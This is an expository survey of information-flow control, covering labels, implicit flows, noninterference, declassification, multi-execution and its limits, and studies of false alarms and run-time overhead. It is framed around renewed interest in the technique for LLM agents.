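# Why Information-Flow Control Saw Little Practical Adoption, and Whether LLM Agents Change That

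## What information-flow control does, and what there is to explain

Information-flow control (IFC) is a family of computer security techniques that label each piece of data with how secret or trustworthy it is, then restrict where the data, and anything computed from it, may go. Researchers have worked on IFC since the 1970s. They have proved strong theorems about it and built compilers and operating systems around it, yet few organisations run it in full. Taint tracking, a weaker related technique, is much more widely used. LLM agents, in which an ordinary program carries out the actions that a language model requests, have revived interest in IFC and in why so few people adopted it before.

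### Where access control stops

Most systems protect data by access control, in which the operating system checks whether a program has permission before it opens a file. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field's first three decades, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out that this check governs only the release of the data, not what happens to it afterwards. Once a program has read the file, it can, through error or malice, pass the contents to anywhere it can write. To keep a secret by access control alone, an owner would have to give permission only to programs that never leak, and access control cannot identify those programs. Encryption leaves the same gap, since the receiving program holds the decrypted text.

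Withholding permissions can't protect private data from a program that needs both the data and internet access to do its job. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of tax software. The software needs the user's private financial records to prepare the return, and it needs the internet to file the return and send its vendor a billing message. The permissions don't stop it from hiding the records in the billing message, and inspecting the message may not help, because a program can disguise what it sends.

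### Labels and the order between them

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the model that most later work builds on. It has storage objects (whole files or single variables), processes that move information between them, and a set of security classes, which later authors usually call labels. A "can flow to" relation between labels defines which moves are allowed. The smallest useful version has two labels, Public and Secret. Public data can flow anywhere, but Secret data can flow only to places labeled Secret.

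Systems with more labels work the same way. Denning's examples include the four military levels from unclassified to top secret, and a records system in which each label is a set of categories drawn from medical, financial and criminal. In the records system, data can move only to a place whose label includes all of the data's categories. When a program combines two inputs, the result takes the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A figure computed from a medical record and a bank statement is therefore labeled both medical and financial.

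Denning derived this structure by requiring the rules to be consistent. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, the rules must also permit copying *a* into *c*; otherwise anyone could get around a ban on that copy by going through *b*. Similar arguments give every pair of labels a join, and the result is a lattice. In practice, this lets a checker examine one operation at a time, because a sequence of legal steps is itself legal.

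The same machinery works for trust. Data labeled Trusted may go anywhere, while data labeled Untrusted must stay out of places that require trusted input. *Securing the Foundations of Practical Information Flow Control* (Algehed, 2019) gives the standard example: text that a stranger types into a web form must not reach a database query uncleaned, because it could contain database commands. Secrecy rules focus on the sink, where data leaves or takes effect, and trust rules focus on the source, where data enters. Sabelfeld and Myers note a limit to the symmetry: a program can also spoil trustworthy data by calculating wrongly, and no rule about flows prevents that.

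### Explicit and implicit flows

Take a program in which H holds a secret, either 0 or 1, and outsiders can read L.

```
1   L := 0
2   L := H
3   if H = 1 then L := 1 else L := 0
4   L := 2
```

Line 2 is an explicit flow because it copies the secret into a public variable. Line 3 is an implicit flow. It assigns only the public constants 1 and 0, but L still ends up equal to H because H determines which branch runs. A checker that compared only the label of each assigned value with the label of the variable would reject line 2 and accept line 3.

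The remedy, which Denning credits to Fenton, is a label on the program counter, the machine's record of where it is in the program. When execution enters a branch whose condition depends on a secret, the program-counter label (usually written *pc*) rises to Secret, and when execution leaves the branch the old label comes back. Every assignment of an expression *e* to a variable *x* then has to satisfy

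`label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x)`

where ⊔ is the join and ⊑ means "can flow to". On line 3 the *pc* is Secret and L is Public, so both assignments fail. Line 4 passes. The program gets there whatever H holds, so arriving there reveals nothing. Ching, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Filament*, an IFC library for the programming language Rust, rely on this same rise and fall of the *pc* label to keep restrictions from outlasting the branch that caused them.

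A variant of line 3 is harder. Suppose L starts at 0 and the program contains only `if H = 1 then L := 1`. When H is 0, a mechanism that watches only this run finds no assignment to check, but an observer can still infer H from L = 0. Denning saw such cases as the main difficulty of enforcement because some of the operations that move information never execute.

The two main ways to enforce IFC are static checking and run-time checking. Static checking examines the source code, including both branches of a conditional, before the program runs. Sabelfeld and Myers say it adds little or no run-time overhead. Run-time checking carries labels along with the data during execution, which takes time and memory, and it has to assume that branches the program did not take could have leaked information. Both raise false alarms, rejecting or blocking flows that could not have leaked anything. Algehed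 gives the example of a program that sets a public variable to 0 and then, if a secret is true, sets it to 0 again. The program leaks nothing, but JSFlow, an interpreter that enforces IFC on JavaScript, halts it whenever the secret is true.

Designers also choose how much data one label covers. Denning's model allows a label on each variable or a single label on a whole process. Process labels are simpler and handle implicit flows automatically, since everything the process writes after reading a secret counts as secret. But they lead to label creep, which Ching and colleagues describe as the label of a long-running process only going up, until the process can no longer produce any public output. Sabelfeld and Myers judged the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", which prescribed run-time labels for secure systems, too restrictive for general use. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control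 Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) finds the same creep in simulated systems of LLM agents. Ching and colleagues cite proofs that fine-grained and coarse-grained labels are equally expressive in theory, but the two differ in how much a programmer has to rearrange a program to satisfy the checker.

### Noninterference and the exceptions to it

IFC aims to guarantee noninterference, which means that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. Smith defines this precisely by comparing two runs of a program whose starting states agree on every public variable but may differ in the secret ones. If both runs finish, their final states must also agree on every public variable.

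By this definition the four-line program above is secure, because line 4 overwrites L with 2 in every run, but the *pc* rule still rejects it. That rejection is a false alarm if outsiders see only the final value of L, but correct if they can read L while the program runs. Whether a program is secure therefore depends on what an attacker can observe, and most definitions leave out some of what an attacker might observe. Smith's definition doesn't count the leak from a program that loops forever when the secret is 1 and stops when it is 0. It also leaves out timing, though he shows a program that ran twice as long for one value of the secret as for the other, only because of how the processor's cache behaved.

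Taken literally, noninterference also forbids things that software has to do. A password check must tell the user whether a guess was right, which reveals a little about the password. A census office publishes totals that depend on private answers. Practical systems therefore provide declassification, a deliberate exception that releases secret data or something derived from it. The matching exception for trust is endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a set purpose. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Confusion Security*, call functions that endorse their callers dangerous but indispensable, because an operating system could not serve applications if untrusted code had no influence on its trusted core.

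The theorem does not cover exceptions, so somebody has to judge whether each one is safe. *Prudent Design Principles for Information Flow Control* (Bastys, Piessens and Sabelfeld, 2018) contrasts two declassifications. One releases the result of comparing a guess with the stored password, and the other releases the password itself. JSFlow accepts both, because it controls only where in the code an exception may appear.

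Taint tracking avoids much of this trouble because it usually follows only explicit flows, so it would catch line 2 of the example and miss line 3. Bastys and colleagues consider it often sufficient when the code is benign and only the input is malicious, as on a web server facing injection attacks, because benign code does not contain branches written to leak data. It fails against malicious code, because an attacker can write code like line 3.

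### What counts as adoption

Counting tools by name would mislead, so it is better to sort them by what they enforce. Bastys and colleagues found "information flow" tools for Android phones that ignore implicit flows, and a "taint tracker" for JavaScript that follows some of them. Full adoption here means enforcement of both explicit and implicit flows, at any granularity, in production software that people other than its researchers depend on. Taint tracking in production counts as adoption of something weaker. Case studies and specialised high-assurance systems count as niche use. Smith mentions one such case study, a poker protocol of about 4,500 lines in Jif, a version of Java with labels.

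Early researchers expected information-flow control to be used more widely. In 1977 Dorothy and Peter Denning wrote in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* that their checking procedure was simple enough to "easily be included in the analysis phase of most existing compilers". About 25 years later, Sabelfeld and Myers found that the research had "relatively little impact" on commercial systems. Smith also reported little practical effect, in a chapter whose latest references date from 2006. He added that the usual explanation, that researchers studied only toy languages, could not be the main one, because Jif and Flow Caml, a relative of the language ML that adds security labels, were already mature.

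Later statements are similar. Schoepe (2018), in *Flexible Information-Flow Control*, described the results as largely unused outside universities and contrasted them with the considerable practical success of taint tracking. Algehed drew the same contrast a year later. Brant, Shrestha and colleagues surveyed run-time methods in *Challenges and Opportunities for Practical and Effective Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* and found that these were still not widely used after more than 40 years. Gouni and Aldrich (2022), in *Static Information Flow Control Made Simpler*, wrote that existing systems "have seen little use". In 2026, Ching and colleagues were still naming obstacles to adoption.

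None of these authors counted deployments, and most were introducing a tool or method of their own, which gave them a reason to present the gap as wide. They also had good reason to cite any success they knew of. Their agreement over two decades is decent evidence that use outside research was rare, though it could miss private systems inside companies, and Meta does run a form of IFC at very large scale. It is much weaker evidence about causes, because authors may blame the problem their own system solves. For example, Gouni and Aldrich blame complicated lattices and offer a system without them, while Ching and colleagues blame custom compilers and offer a library that needs none.

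### Six explanations and what each predicts

Six explanations recur. They can all be partly true, and they reinforce one another. For example, a programmer who cannot understand an error message may declassify data just to get rid of it. But we should expect different evidence depending on which explanation is the main cause.

The oldest explanation is the annotation burden, the work of writing the labels. According to *Harpocrates* (2024), developers using JFlow, the forerunner of Jif, must know where all the sensitive data is and what each item requires. Inference helps, as Smith explains, because a compiler can work out most labels from the few that a programmer supplies. If labelling were the main obstacle, finished applications should contain many annotations for their size, and tools that infer most of them should have found users that older tools did not. If those tools also went unused,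 that would count against this explanation.

A second explanation is that IFC is hard to apply to existing code and libraries. Ching and colleagues stress the effort of rewriting large systems in a special language and of maintaining a compiler that has to keep up with the ordinary one. Algehed adds that old code, written without a checker in mind, sets off false alarms. To apply their rules to even one function in Rocket, a popular web framework, Gouni and Aldrich first had to move several assignments out of a conditional. If this explanation is right, checkers should flag many harmless flows in ordinary working software, builders should report spending much of their effort on wrapping libraries, and new projects should adopt IFC noticeably more often than old ones.

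Unhelpful error messages may also have kept programmers away. With implicit flows, the line the checker rejects can be far from the line that caused the problem. In the Rocket example, the exception had to go after two nested conditionals rather than at the call that handled the cryptographic key, because both conditions also depended on the key. A programmer who sees only "illegal flow" has to work this out. If error messages were the main obstacle, programmers in studies should understand the policy but fail to fix the code, clearer messages should markedly raise their success rate, and people who had learned the tools should keep using them.

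The complaint about pressure to declassify concerns the value of the guarantee more than the labour of getting it. Smith calls strict noninterference too heavy-handed for many practical situations. If nearly every useful program needs exceptions, the noninterference theorem covers the parts nobody was worried about, and reviewers must still read the rest by hand. Finished applications should then contain many declassifications, including some that serve no policy. When Ching and colleagues rewrote the example applications of Cocoon, an earlier Rust library, they could drop 12 declassifications and unchecked operations as unnecessary. This gives the complaint some support, but it also suggests that better tools can remove some of the exceptions.

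Weak demand would make the other complaints secondary. Buyers may never have asked for the guarantee, because the people whose data leaks seldom choose the software. If so, even cheap, mature tools should go unused. Organisations should adopt IFC mainly when a regulator, a contract or a very costly failure forces them to, and then pay whatever the labels and rewriting cost. But the spread of taint tracking suggests that demand isn't absent altogether. Some firms clearly will pay to know where data goes, so they may lack demand only for the stronger guarantee.

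The last candidate is performance, which matters mainly for run-time enforcement. Run-time labels slow programs down, and results in *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) suggest that methods which leave secure programs unchanged by running them several times are likely to have large overheads. Static checking avoids nearly all of this overhead. If speed were decisive, static tools such as Jif should have spread while run-time tools did not, and organisations that abandoned run-time enforcement should cite the slowdown as their reason.

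## What theory says about enforcing flows in existing code

An organisation that wants IFC for software it already runs needs a method that stops every leak, leaves harmless programs alone and doesn't take too many resources. Theorists have worked out how far these requirements conflict. Most of the conflict shows up in a three-line program, where s is secret (1 for true, 0 for false) and outsiders can read the output.

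```
1   p := 0
2   if s then p := 0
3   output p
```

The output is always 0, yet this is the program that JSFlow halts when s is true.

### Why a sound checker rejects some harmless programs

A static checker that applies the *pc* rule rejects line 2, because the line assigns to a public variable inside a secret branch. A cleverer checker could notice that both assignments write 0 and let the program through. But cleverness can't remove false alarms altogether. Suppose line 2 instead reads

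`if s then { run Q; p := 1 }`

where Q is some other program that takes no input. If Q eventually finishes, the output equals s and the program leaks. If Q runs forever, p never becomes 1, and the program is secure under the usual definition of noninterference, which doesn't count leaks through endless loops. A checker that always answered correctly would therefore also tell us whether Q finishes, for any Q we cared to insert. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. So a checker that always gives an answer and never passes a leaky program (a "sound" one) has to reject some secure programs too.

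Explicit flows don't have this problem. Algehed explains that they depend on how the program is written, and a checker can find them in polynomial time, while implicit flows depend on what the program would do. Taint tracking usually leaves out implicit flows, which are harder to find.

### Why a monitor can't just let the program continue

A run-time monitor works with the actual value of s, but it follows only the branch the program takes. The simplest sound rule is "no sensitive upgrade", which forbids assignments to public variables while the *pc* is Secret. Our program skips the assignment and outputs 0 when s is false, but the monitor halts it at line 2 when s is true. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that the rule halts a program even if it never uses the variable again.

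The obvious repair is to let the assignment happen and change p's label to Secret. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, explain why this leaks. Their example, with the variables renamed, goes like this:

```
1   p := 1;  q := 1
2   if s then p := 0
3   if p then q := 0
4   output q
```

If s is true, p becomes 0 and its label becomes Secret. Line 3 then does nothing, so q stays 1 and Public. If s is false, line 2 does nothing, so p stays 1 and Public. Line 3 then branches on p, which is labeled Public, and sets q to 0, so q stays Public. The output equals s in both cases, and the monitor detects no violation in either. It misses the leak because p carries information about s in both runs but is labeled Secret in only one.

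Austin and Flanagan's "permissive upgrade" rule adds a third label, "partially leaked", for this kind of data. The program may write to p on line 2, but p then carries the new label. The monitor halts the program if it branches on a partially leaked variable, calls a function held in one, or uses one as the address for an assignment. The leaky program now gets as far as line 3 before it stops.

Permissive upgrade helps programs that overwrite the suspicious value before they use it. One of Austin and Flanagan's examples sets a public variable to false inside a secret branch, sets it back to true right after the branch, and returns it. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule halts this harmless program, but permissive upgrade lets it finish because the second assignment makes the variable Public again. They also prove that any run that finishes under no sensitive upgrade finishes under permissive upgrade.

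Our original three-line program benefits less. Algehed lists it among the programs that permissive upgrade accepts, but under the 2009 rules p is already labeled partially leaked when execution reaches line 3, so an output that accepts only Public data would still have to reject it.

A programmer can avoid many of the remaining halts by marking p as Secret just before the branch that uses it, so that the label is the same in every run. This adds annotation work, and Austin and Flanagan proposed collecting the marks as users run the program. A web application would first be released in a version that inserts missing marks as it runs but does not yet guarantee any security. Once new marks stopped appearing, the developer would release it again with the strict rule switched on. Some users might still hit a halt on a path that nobody had tried before.

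*Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, by Russo and Sabelfeld, proves a limit on what better rules of this kind can achieve. When labels can change during a run, as p's did above, no sound monitor that inspects neither the code ahead nor the branch not taken can accept every program that a standard static checker accepts. When labels stay fixed, such a monitor accepts more programs than the checker. Russo and Sabelfeld propose a hybrid monitor that also analyses the branch the program skipped. It can accept more programs than the static checker even when labels change, but it needs the program's code.

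### Running the program once per label

Secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens introduced in 2010, avoids false alarms by never raising an alarm. It runs a separate copy of the program for each label. Each copy gets the real inputs that its label allows it to read, with dummy values in place of the others, and the system keeps only the outputs that belong to that copy's label. With two labels and s equal to 1, the three-line program runs like this:

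| Line | Public copy (dummy value s = 0) | Secret copy (real value s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| `p := 0` | p is 0 | p is 0 |
| `if s then p := 0` | skips the assignment | p is 0 again |
| `output p` | system releases 0 | system discards the output |

Outsiders get 0, just as they would have without enforcement. The public copy never had the real s, so its output can't depend on s. If line 2 said `p := 1` instead, the original program would leak, but the public copy would still always output 0. Algehed calls this a form of program repair, since it changes leaky programs without reporting them.

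Researchers call a method transparent if it leaves the behaviour of already secure programs unchanged. *On the Foundations of Practical Language-Based Security* (Algehed, 2021) compares this with address space randomisation, a defence that shuffles where a program sits in memory. Switching it on rarely changes how well-behaved software works, so it suits software that nobody wants to rewrite. Multi-execution was meant to offer something similar for information flow, with a much stronger guarantee. It doesn't need the source code, so in principle it works for any programming language.

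The transparency guarantee applies only to programs that already satisfy noninterference, and a password check does not. Under plain multi-execution, the public copy would compare every guess with a dummy password, so such programs still need declassification.

Dummy values can also make a copy loop forever when the original program would have finished. Until 2020, no one knew whether any method could be transparent for all programs that satisfy the usual definition, which ignores infinite loops. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* showed that this is possible. For each copy, its method interleaves runs with different possible values for the hidden inputs and uses the first run that finishes. This search can take an exponential number of runs.

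Multiple facets, a related method by Austin and Flanagan, keeps several values in each variable instead of running several whole programs. In the three-line program, s would hold ⟨Secret ? 1 : 0⟩, meaning 1 for a reader cleared for secrets and 0 for everyone else. At line 2 the interpreter runs the assignment only for the secret view, so p is 0 in both views. If that line had `p := 1` instead, p would become ⟨Secret ? 1 : 0⟩ and everyone else would still read 0. Work that is the same for every reader happens only once. However, the method requires changing the language's interpreter, and the guarantee no longer covers leaks through whether the program finishes.

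### Why the cost depends on how labels combine

The original form of multi-execution runs a copy of the program for each label. Two labels require two runs, which many applications could tolerate. But Algehed notes that a social network the size of Facebook would need several billion labels to give every user one. Later versions run copies only for combinations of labels that appear in the input. This helps when few people's data are involved, but the number of combinations grows as more people's data are included.

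In *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow*, Algehed and Flanagan (2021) consider a system with three people's data. If the labels distinguish every possible group of people, the system must run the program eight times: once with nobody's data, three times with one person's, three times with two people's and once with everybody's. For *n* people, it needs 2ⁿ runs. In a flat arrangement, where data from any two people simply gets the top label, three people need five runs and *n* people need at most *n* + 2. For 20 people, that is at most 22 runs instead of 1,048,576.

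The flat arrangement can't label a result as readable by Alice and Bob but not Charlie. Some applications never need such labels. Algehed and Flanagan point to case studies that used flat labels to keep users apart in serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs small functions on demand.

### What the 2020 results prove

*Transparent IFC Enforcement* examines whether a better design could avoid the overhead of multi-execution. Its first main result is that every possible secure and transparent method can be converted into a form of multi-execution that is also secure and transparent. To convert a method, one applies it to a program to see which labels appear on the output, then runs the original program once for each of those labels and keeps the matching outputs. If the original method is fast on secure programs, the converted one is too, up to a polynomial factor.

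The theorem shows that any fast transparent method would give us a fast way to do multi-execution, and Algehed and Flanagan knew of none. It doesn't prove that every transparent method must run the program several times.

The second result is an outright impossibility. It covers black-box methods, which can run the program on inputs of their choice but can't read its code. Suppose 100 people each contribute one item of data. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of them, so a method that makes only a manageable number of test runs must leave some group G whose data it never tries alone. Now consider three programs:

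- *Empty* never outputs anything.
- *At least* outputs a mark that G can read whenever the input includes all of G's data.
- *Exactly* outputs the same mark, but only if the input includes G's data and nobody else's.

The first two are secure. The third leaks, because a missing mark tells G that somebody outside the group contributed data.

When the method runs *Exactly* on everybody's data, it never tries G alone, so all its tests come out as they would for *Empty*. Transparency requires it to leave *Empty* unchanged, so it must output nothing. When the method runs *Exactly* on only G's data, it encounters no labels from outside G, so it can't build a test that would distinguish *Exactly* from *At least*, and it must output the mark. G can tell the two cases apart, so the method leaks. The method can avoid this leak only by testing every group, and the number of groups doubles with each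 extra person.

The proof requires that labels can distinguish arbitrary groups drawn from an unlimited number of people, and that the method can know only a finite number of those labels in advance. It covers programs that take all their input at the start and produce their output at the end, though according to the paper there is no reason to expect interactive programs to be easier. The model has no declassification. The bound is for the worst case, and according to the paper, multi-execution can still suit small sets of labels and good average performance remains possible.

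Whether transparent enforcement can be efficient is still an open question for methods that read the code. Algehed and Flanagan conjecture that it is impossible there too, because choosing the right runs seems to require answering arbitrarily hard questions about what a program will do. They add that unconditional lower bounds of this kind are hard to prove, and suggest trying a weaker version first. In particular cases, a programmer who studies the code can mark which runs are unnecessary and reduce the overhead from exponential to polynomial, but Algehed and Flanagan doubt that a tool could do this automatically for every program.

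### Reworking the program instead

Another way to keep overhead low is to accept that programs will have to change. *IFC Inside* (Heule, Stefan and colleagues, 2015) splits an application into isolated tasks, gives each task one label, and checks only the messages between them. Code inside a task runs as before, in an unmodified language, and the checks add little overhead because they are rare. The drawback is label creep. If the three-line program ran as a single task, it could produce no public output after reading s, so a programmer would have to move the work on s into its own task. That is easy with three lines but harder in an old application where secret and public data share the same structures.

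The theorems therefore rule out a retrofit that always avoids both false alarms and slowdowns, at least for black-box methods and many interacting parties. They support two of the explanations for low adoption, the clash with existing code and the overhead of run-time enforcement. How strongly they do so depends on how often ordinary software runs into the bad cases, which can't be settled by proof. Algehed argues that code resembling line 2 arises naturally when records with different labels share an event queue or a hash table. This is plausible, but we would have to count false alarms and measure slowdowns on real programs to know how much it matters.

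The theorems explain less about why few people adopted IFC. With only Public and Secret labels, multi-execution needs just two runs, and researchers built it into a browser, FlowFox, so an exponential bound can't explain why it wasn't widely adopted in that setting. The difficulty of retrofitting old code also doesn't explain why most teams starting new projects chose not to write their programs to suit a static checker from the start.

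## Experiments on existing software: false alarms and slowdowns

The theorems show that a sound checker must reject some harmless programs, but not how often this happens in ordinary software. *Implicit Flows*, a 2008 paper by King, Hicks and colleagues, measured the frequency to find out why programmers used tools that follow only explicit flows, such as the taint modes of Perl and Ruby, but seldom used compilers that enforce noninterference.

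### 887 alarms in six security functions

King and colleagues used JLift, an extension of the Jif compiler that checks ordinary Java code. The user labels a few sources and sinks, and JLift traces the data within and between procedures. They ran it on six functions from two libraries. Three were the password, interactive-prompt and public-key login methods in J2SSH, a library for secure remote access. The others were RSA encryption, DES encryption and MD5 hashing in the Bouncy Castle cryptography library. They chose this code because it handles secrets directly and often branches on them, so a checker for implicit flows should be most useful there.

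They then examined the alarms by hand, counting an alarm as true if they could confirm that the program could follow the flagged path, and as false otherwise. Of 887 alarms, 162 were true and 725 (82%) were false. All 17 alarms about explicit flows were true, but only 145 of the 870 about implicit flows were.

Implicit flows therefore accounted for 89% of the real leaks and all of the false alarms. A tool limited to explicit flows would have raised 17 correct alarms on this code and missed 145 leaks, including every leak in the login methods. The share of implicit-flow alarms that were false varied a lot between functions, from 3 of 7 for password login to 199 of 205 for MD5.

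Most of the false alarms came from exceptions, the errors that interrupt a Java program when an operation fails.

| Cause of the alarm | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit flow without an exception | 46 | 14 |
| Null pointer | 475 | 455 |
| Array index out of bounds | 233 | 204 |
| Invalid class cast | 24 | 22 |
| Negative array size | 20 | 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 5 | 5 |
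| Other exceptions | 67 | 0 |

The five named exceptions are "unchecked", so a Java method can throw them without declaring them. Together they caused 757 alarms, and 706 of these (93%) were false. King and colleagues never counted an alarm as false if the code threw the exception deliberately, which helps explain the zero in the last row. Their breakdown does not account for five of the false alarms. They also give the number of exception alarms as 845 in their introduction, but only the 824 in their results fits the other counts.

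A simplified piece of the public-key login code shows how a null pointer creates an alarm:

```
1   accepted := acceptKey(user, key)
2   if accepted then
3       auth.sendMessage(reply)
```

The value of `accepted` is secret, so the *pc* label is Secret on line 3, which calls a method on `auth`. If `auth` were null, Java would throw an exception, and the server would crash if nothing caught it. This could happen only after the server had accepted the key, so anyone who noticed the crash would learn that the key was good. JLift therefore raises an alarm unless it can prove that `auth` is never null. The analysis it inherits from Jif can prove this only for local variables, not for a method's arguments or an object's fields, so JLift flags line 3 even if every caller passes a non-null object.

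One such alarm leads to others. If line 3 might throw an exception, then whether the program reaches line 4 also depends on the secret, so a sound checker has to treat the code that follows as part of the secret branch. Every later operation that might fail is then another possible leak. In the DES code that prepares the key, JLift flagged nearly every line because of array lookups that might go out of bounds. King and colleagues confirmed by hand that none of them could, but a tool would have needed the contents of several fixed tables to prove this.

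So many of the false alarms come from unchecked exceptions that a cruder checker, one that ignored them, might be more useful. By King and colleagues' counts, it would have raised 130 alarms, at most 19 of them false, but missed 51 real leaks. They suggested the less drastic step of reporting explicit flows first, then implicit flows through ordinary branches, and exceptions last. They also pointed out that languages without null pointers, such as Flow Caml, avoid the largest category of false alarms. The 82% figure therefore reflects Java and a weak null-pointer analysis as well as IFC itself, and it comes from only six functions.

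Jif programmers can't leave the exception alarms until last, because their programs won't compile until they have dealt with them. King and colleagues examined Civitas, a remote voting system with over 13,000 lines of Jif, and counted 568 blocks that catch an unexpected exception and do nothing with it, roughly one for every 23 lines. The programmers had named the exception `imposs`, for impossible, in 429 of them. Such a block keeps the exception from revealing anything, but it also hides a real fault if the programmer was wrong to think the exception couldn't happen.

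King and colleagues counted any real violation of noninterference as a true alarm and did not rate its severity, so a true alarm in this study is not necessarily a security hole. One true alarm concerned the size of the encrypted output, which depends on the size of the secret input. Others concerned leaks that revealed a username was valid, but only to someone who had already supplied the right password.

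### Which flows mattered in JavaScript

In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) collected 56 programs with known security problems and asked which flows a monitor had to follow to detect the problems. Forty-six were server-side programs: 19 let attackers inject commands, 20 could be stalled by text crafted to make pattern matching extremely slow, and 7 could expose leftover contents of memory. The other 10 ran in the browser and extracted private details, such as which fonts a user had installed or which links they had visited.

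Because Staicu and colleagues used run-time monitoring, they divided implicit flows into two kinds. A flow is "observable" when an assignment inside a branch that depends on a secret runs, and "hidden" when the program reveals the secret by skipping that assignment. To count the hidden flows, they ran each program repeatedly under the permissive-upgrade rule and automatically inserted the marks that Austin and Flanagan had proposed. Their monitor counted violations without halting the program.

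All but one of the programs had explicit flows, and only five had hidden flows. Taint tracking was enough to detect the known problem in all 46 server-side programs. For some of the browser programs, the monitor also had to track observable implicit flows. No program had a security problem that could be detected only by tracking hidden flows.

In five of the server-side programs, tracking observable implicit flows produced extra reports of data reaching a sink, none of which revealed an exploitable flaw. It also worsened label creep. The share of assignments that carried a sensitive label was about 45% lower under taint tracking than under observable tracking. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule would have halted programs at 5.46 times as many places in the code as permissive upgrade, and most of the permissive-upgrade halts were false alarms.

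One of the vulnerable programs, a library called mongo-parse, shows how a harmless implicit flow arises. If an untrusted user sends it a database query that is a function, the library passes the query to `eval`, which runs text as code. This is an explicit flow and a real vulnerability. In the same branch, the library also stores the constant `$` in a new object. A monitor that follows implicit flows labels the constant untrusted, because the user's input determined whether the program stored it. If the library later passed that constant to `eval`, the monitor would report a violation, even though the user could not have changed the constant.

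King and colleagues found that most true leaks were implicit, while Staicu and colleagues found that tracking explicit flows was enough to catch most real problems. The results are compatible because King and colleagues counted every flow that revealed any information, while Staicu and colleagues started from vulnerabilities that somebody knew how to exploit.

The JavaScript sample probably favours taint tracking, because it contains problems that earlier researchers had already found, and flaws that involve only implicit flows are harder to find. Staicu and colleagues also note that their monitor could miss hidden flows where the tests covered too few branches. For 54% of the programs, the tests took both sides of every branch that depended on sensitive data, but for some they covered very few of these branches.

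### Why taint tracking ignores implicit flows, and what it misses

The usual argument for ignoring implicit flows is that they rarely do harm when the programmer is honest. Seeing which way a program branches on a secret reveals one bit. To leak a whole password this way, a program would have to test it piece by piece and output each result. Honest programmers seldom write such code by accident, and an attacker who controls only the program's input can't add it. Similarly, untrusted input may determine whether a command runs, but this usually matters much less than control over what the command contains.

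The browser programs show how the argument fails for malicious code. The browser's same-origin policy stops a script from reading the contents of an image that belongs to another site. To detect whether the user is logged in to that site, scripts instead measure the image's width and branch on the result. Staicu and colleagues expect attackers to use more sophisticated flows once defences block simple ones, so a survey of today's attacks may understate what a taint tracker would miss once it was widely used.

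Some implicit flows in non-malicious code are dangerous too. King and colleagues give the example of a function that compares a secret number with one chosen by the caller and reports which is larger. Each call reveals one bit, but the caller can halve the remaining range each time and recover a 32-bit secret in 32 calls. They also cite encryption software that could leak its private key because it reported the stage at which decryption failed. In both cases the attacker supplies the repetition from outside, so the program needs no malicious loop.

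Trackers that work on machine code lose more than this. Sapountzis, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *MITOS*, describe a program that converts a string to another format by looking up each character in a table:

`Output[i] := table[Input[i]]`

The output carries the same information as the input. A checker for a programming language would give it the input's label, because `Input[i]` is part of the expression. But many machine-level trackers follow only the value that the processor loads from memory, not the address used to find it. The table isn't sensitive, so the whole output string ends up unlabeled. According to Sapountzis and colleagues, compression, encryption and string handling all involve such flows, which they group with branches as "indirect" flows.

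Brant and colleagues, who reviewed 50 works on run-time tracking in their 2021 survey, argue that indirect flows matter even when the goal is to protect trusted data. They cite an analysis of attacks that take over a program's execution, in which tracking missed many attacks unless it followed indirect flows.

Following every indirect flow labels too much data. If a program's stack pointer picks up a label, for instance, everything the program reads from the stack becomes labeled, and the label soon covers most of memory. For each indirect flow, an algorithm by Sapountzis and colleagues weighs the information lost by dropping a label against the excess labeling caused by spreading it. In a test with a real attack, the algorithm reduced time and memory overhead by up to 40% and marked more of the suspicious bytes. But a tracker that drops some labels can't guarantee noninterference.

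### What tracking costs at run time

Brant and colleagues give two main reasons why people rarely use run-time tracking in practice. It has high overhead, and most trackers miss indirect flows. Their leading example of overhead is the 56-fold slowdown that Navaki Arefi, Alexander and colleagues report in *FAROS*. FAROS runs a whole Windows computer inside QEMU, a program that imitates a processor in software. For each byte, it lists the network connections, files and processes that the byte has passed through.

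The 56-fold figure compares FAROS with QEMU alone, and QEMU is already much slower than a real processor. However, FAROS is a tool for malware analysts, and Navaki Arefi and colleagues state that performance was not a priority. The figure therefore shows how much very detailed tracking can slow software, but it's a poor estimate of the slowdown in a system designed for production. The slowdown also depends on the type of work. Another whole-system tool in the survey, built to help programmers visualise what software does, ran database operations about 100 times slower on average but slowed compression only a little.

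Bosman, Slowinska and Bos (2011), in *Minemu*, asked whether such slowdowns are unavoidable or come from adding tracking to emulators not designed for it. They wrote an emulator from scratch for taint tracking, to detect attacks that corrupt memory. It slowed real, complex applications by a factor of 1.5 to 3, compared with roughly 10 for typical trackers of the time. Much of the earlier overhead was therefore avoidable, but a server that takes twice as long to do its work is still expensive to run.

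Tracking can slow programs less when it works with variables instead of machine instructions. TaintDroid, a research version of Android that follows private data through apps, uses the virtual machine that runs those apps, so it can label whole variables, messages and files instead of every byte. Brant and colleagues report an overhead below 32% on small test programs that only calculate, and negligible overhead on interactive apps. TaintDroid doesn't follow implicit flows, so an app could be written to evade it.

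For JavaScript, Staicu and colleagues counted the operations a monitor performs on labels, which is only a rough guide to running time. In the browser programs, the average rose from 5,919 operations with taint tracking to 19,555 when the monitor also tracked observable implicit flows. In the programs vulnerable to slow pattern matching, it rose from 210 to 540. The average for the injection programs hardly changed, but a single program accounts for nearly all of it, so it is a poor guide to the other 18. Tracking hidden flows as well required only slightly more operations in every group.

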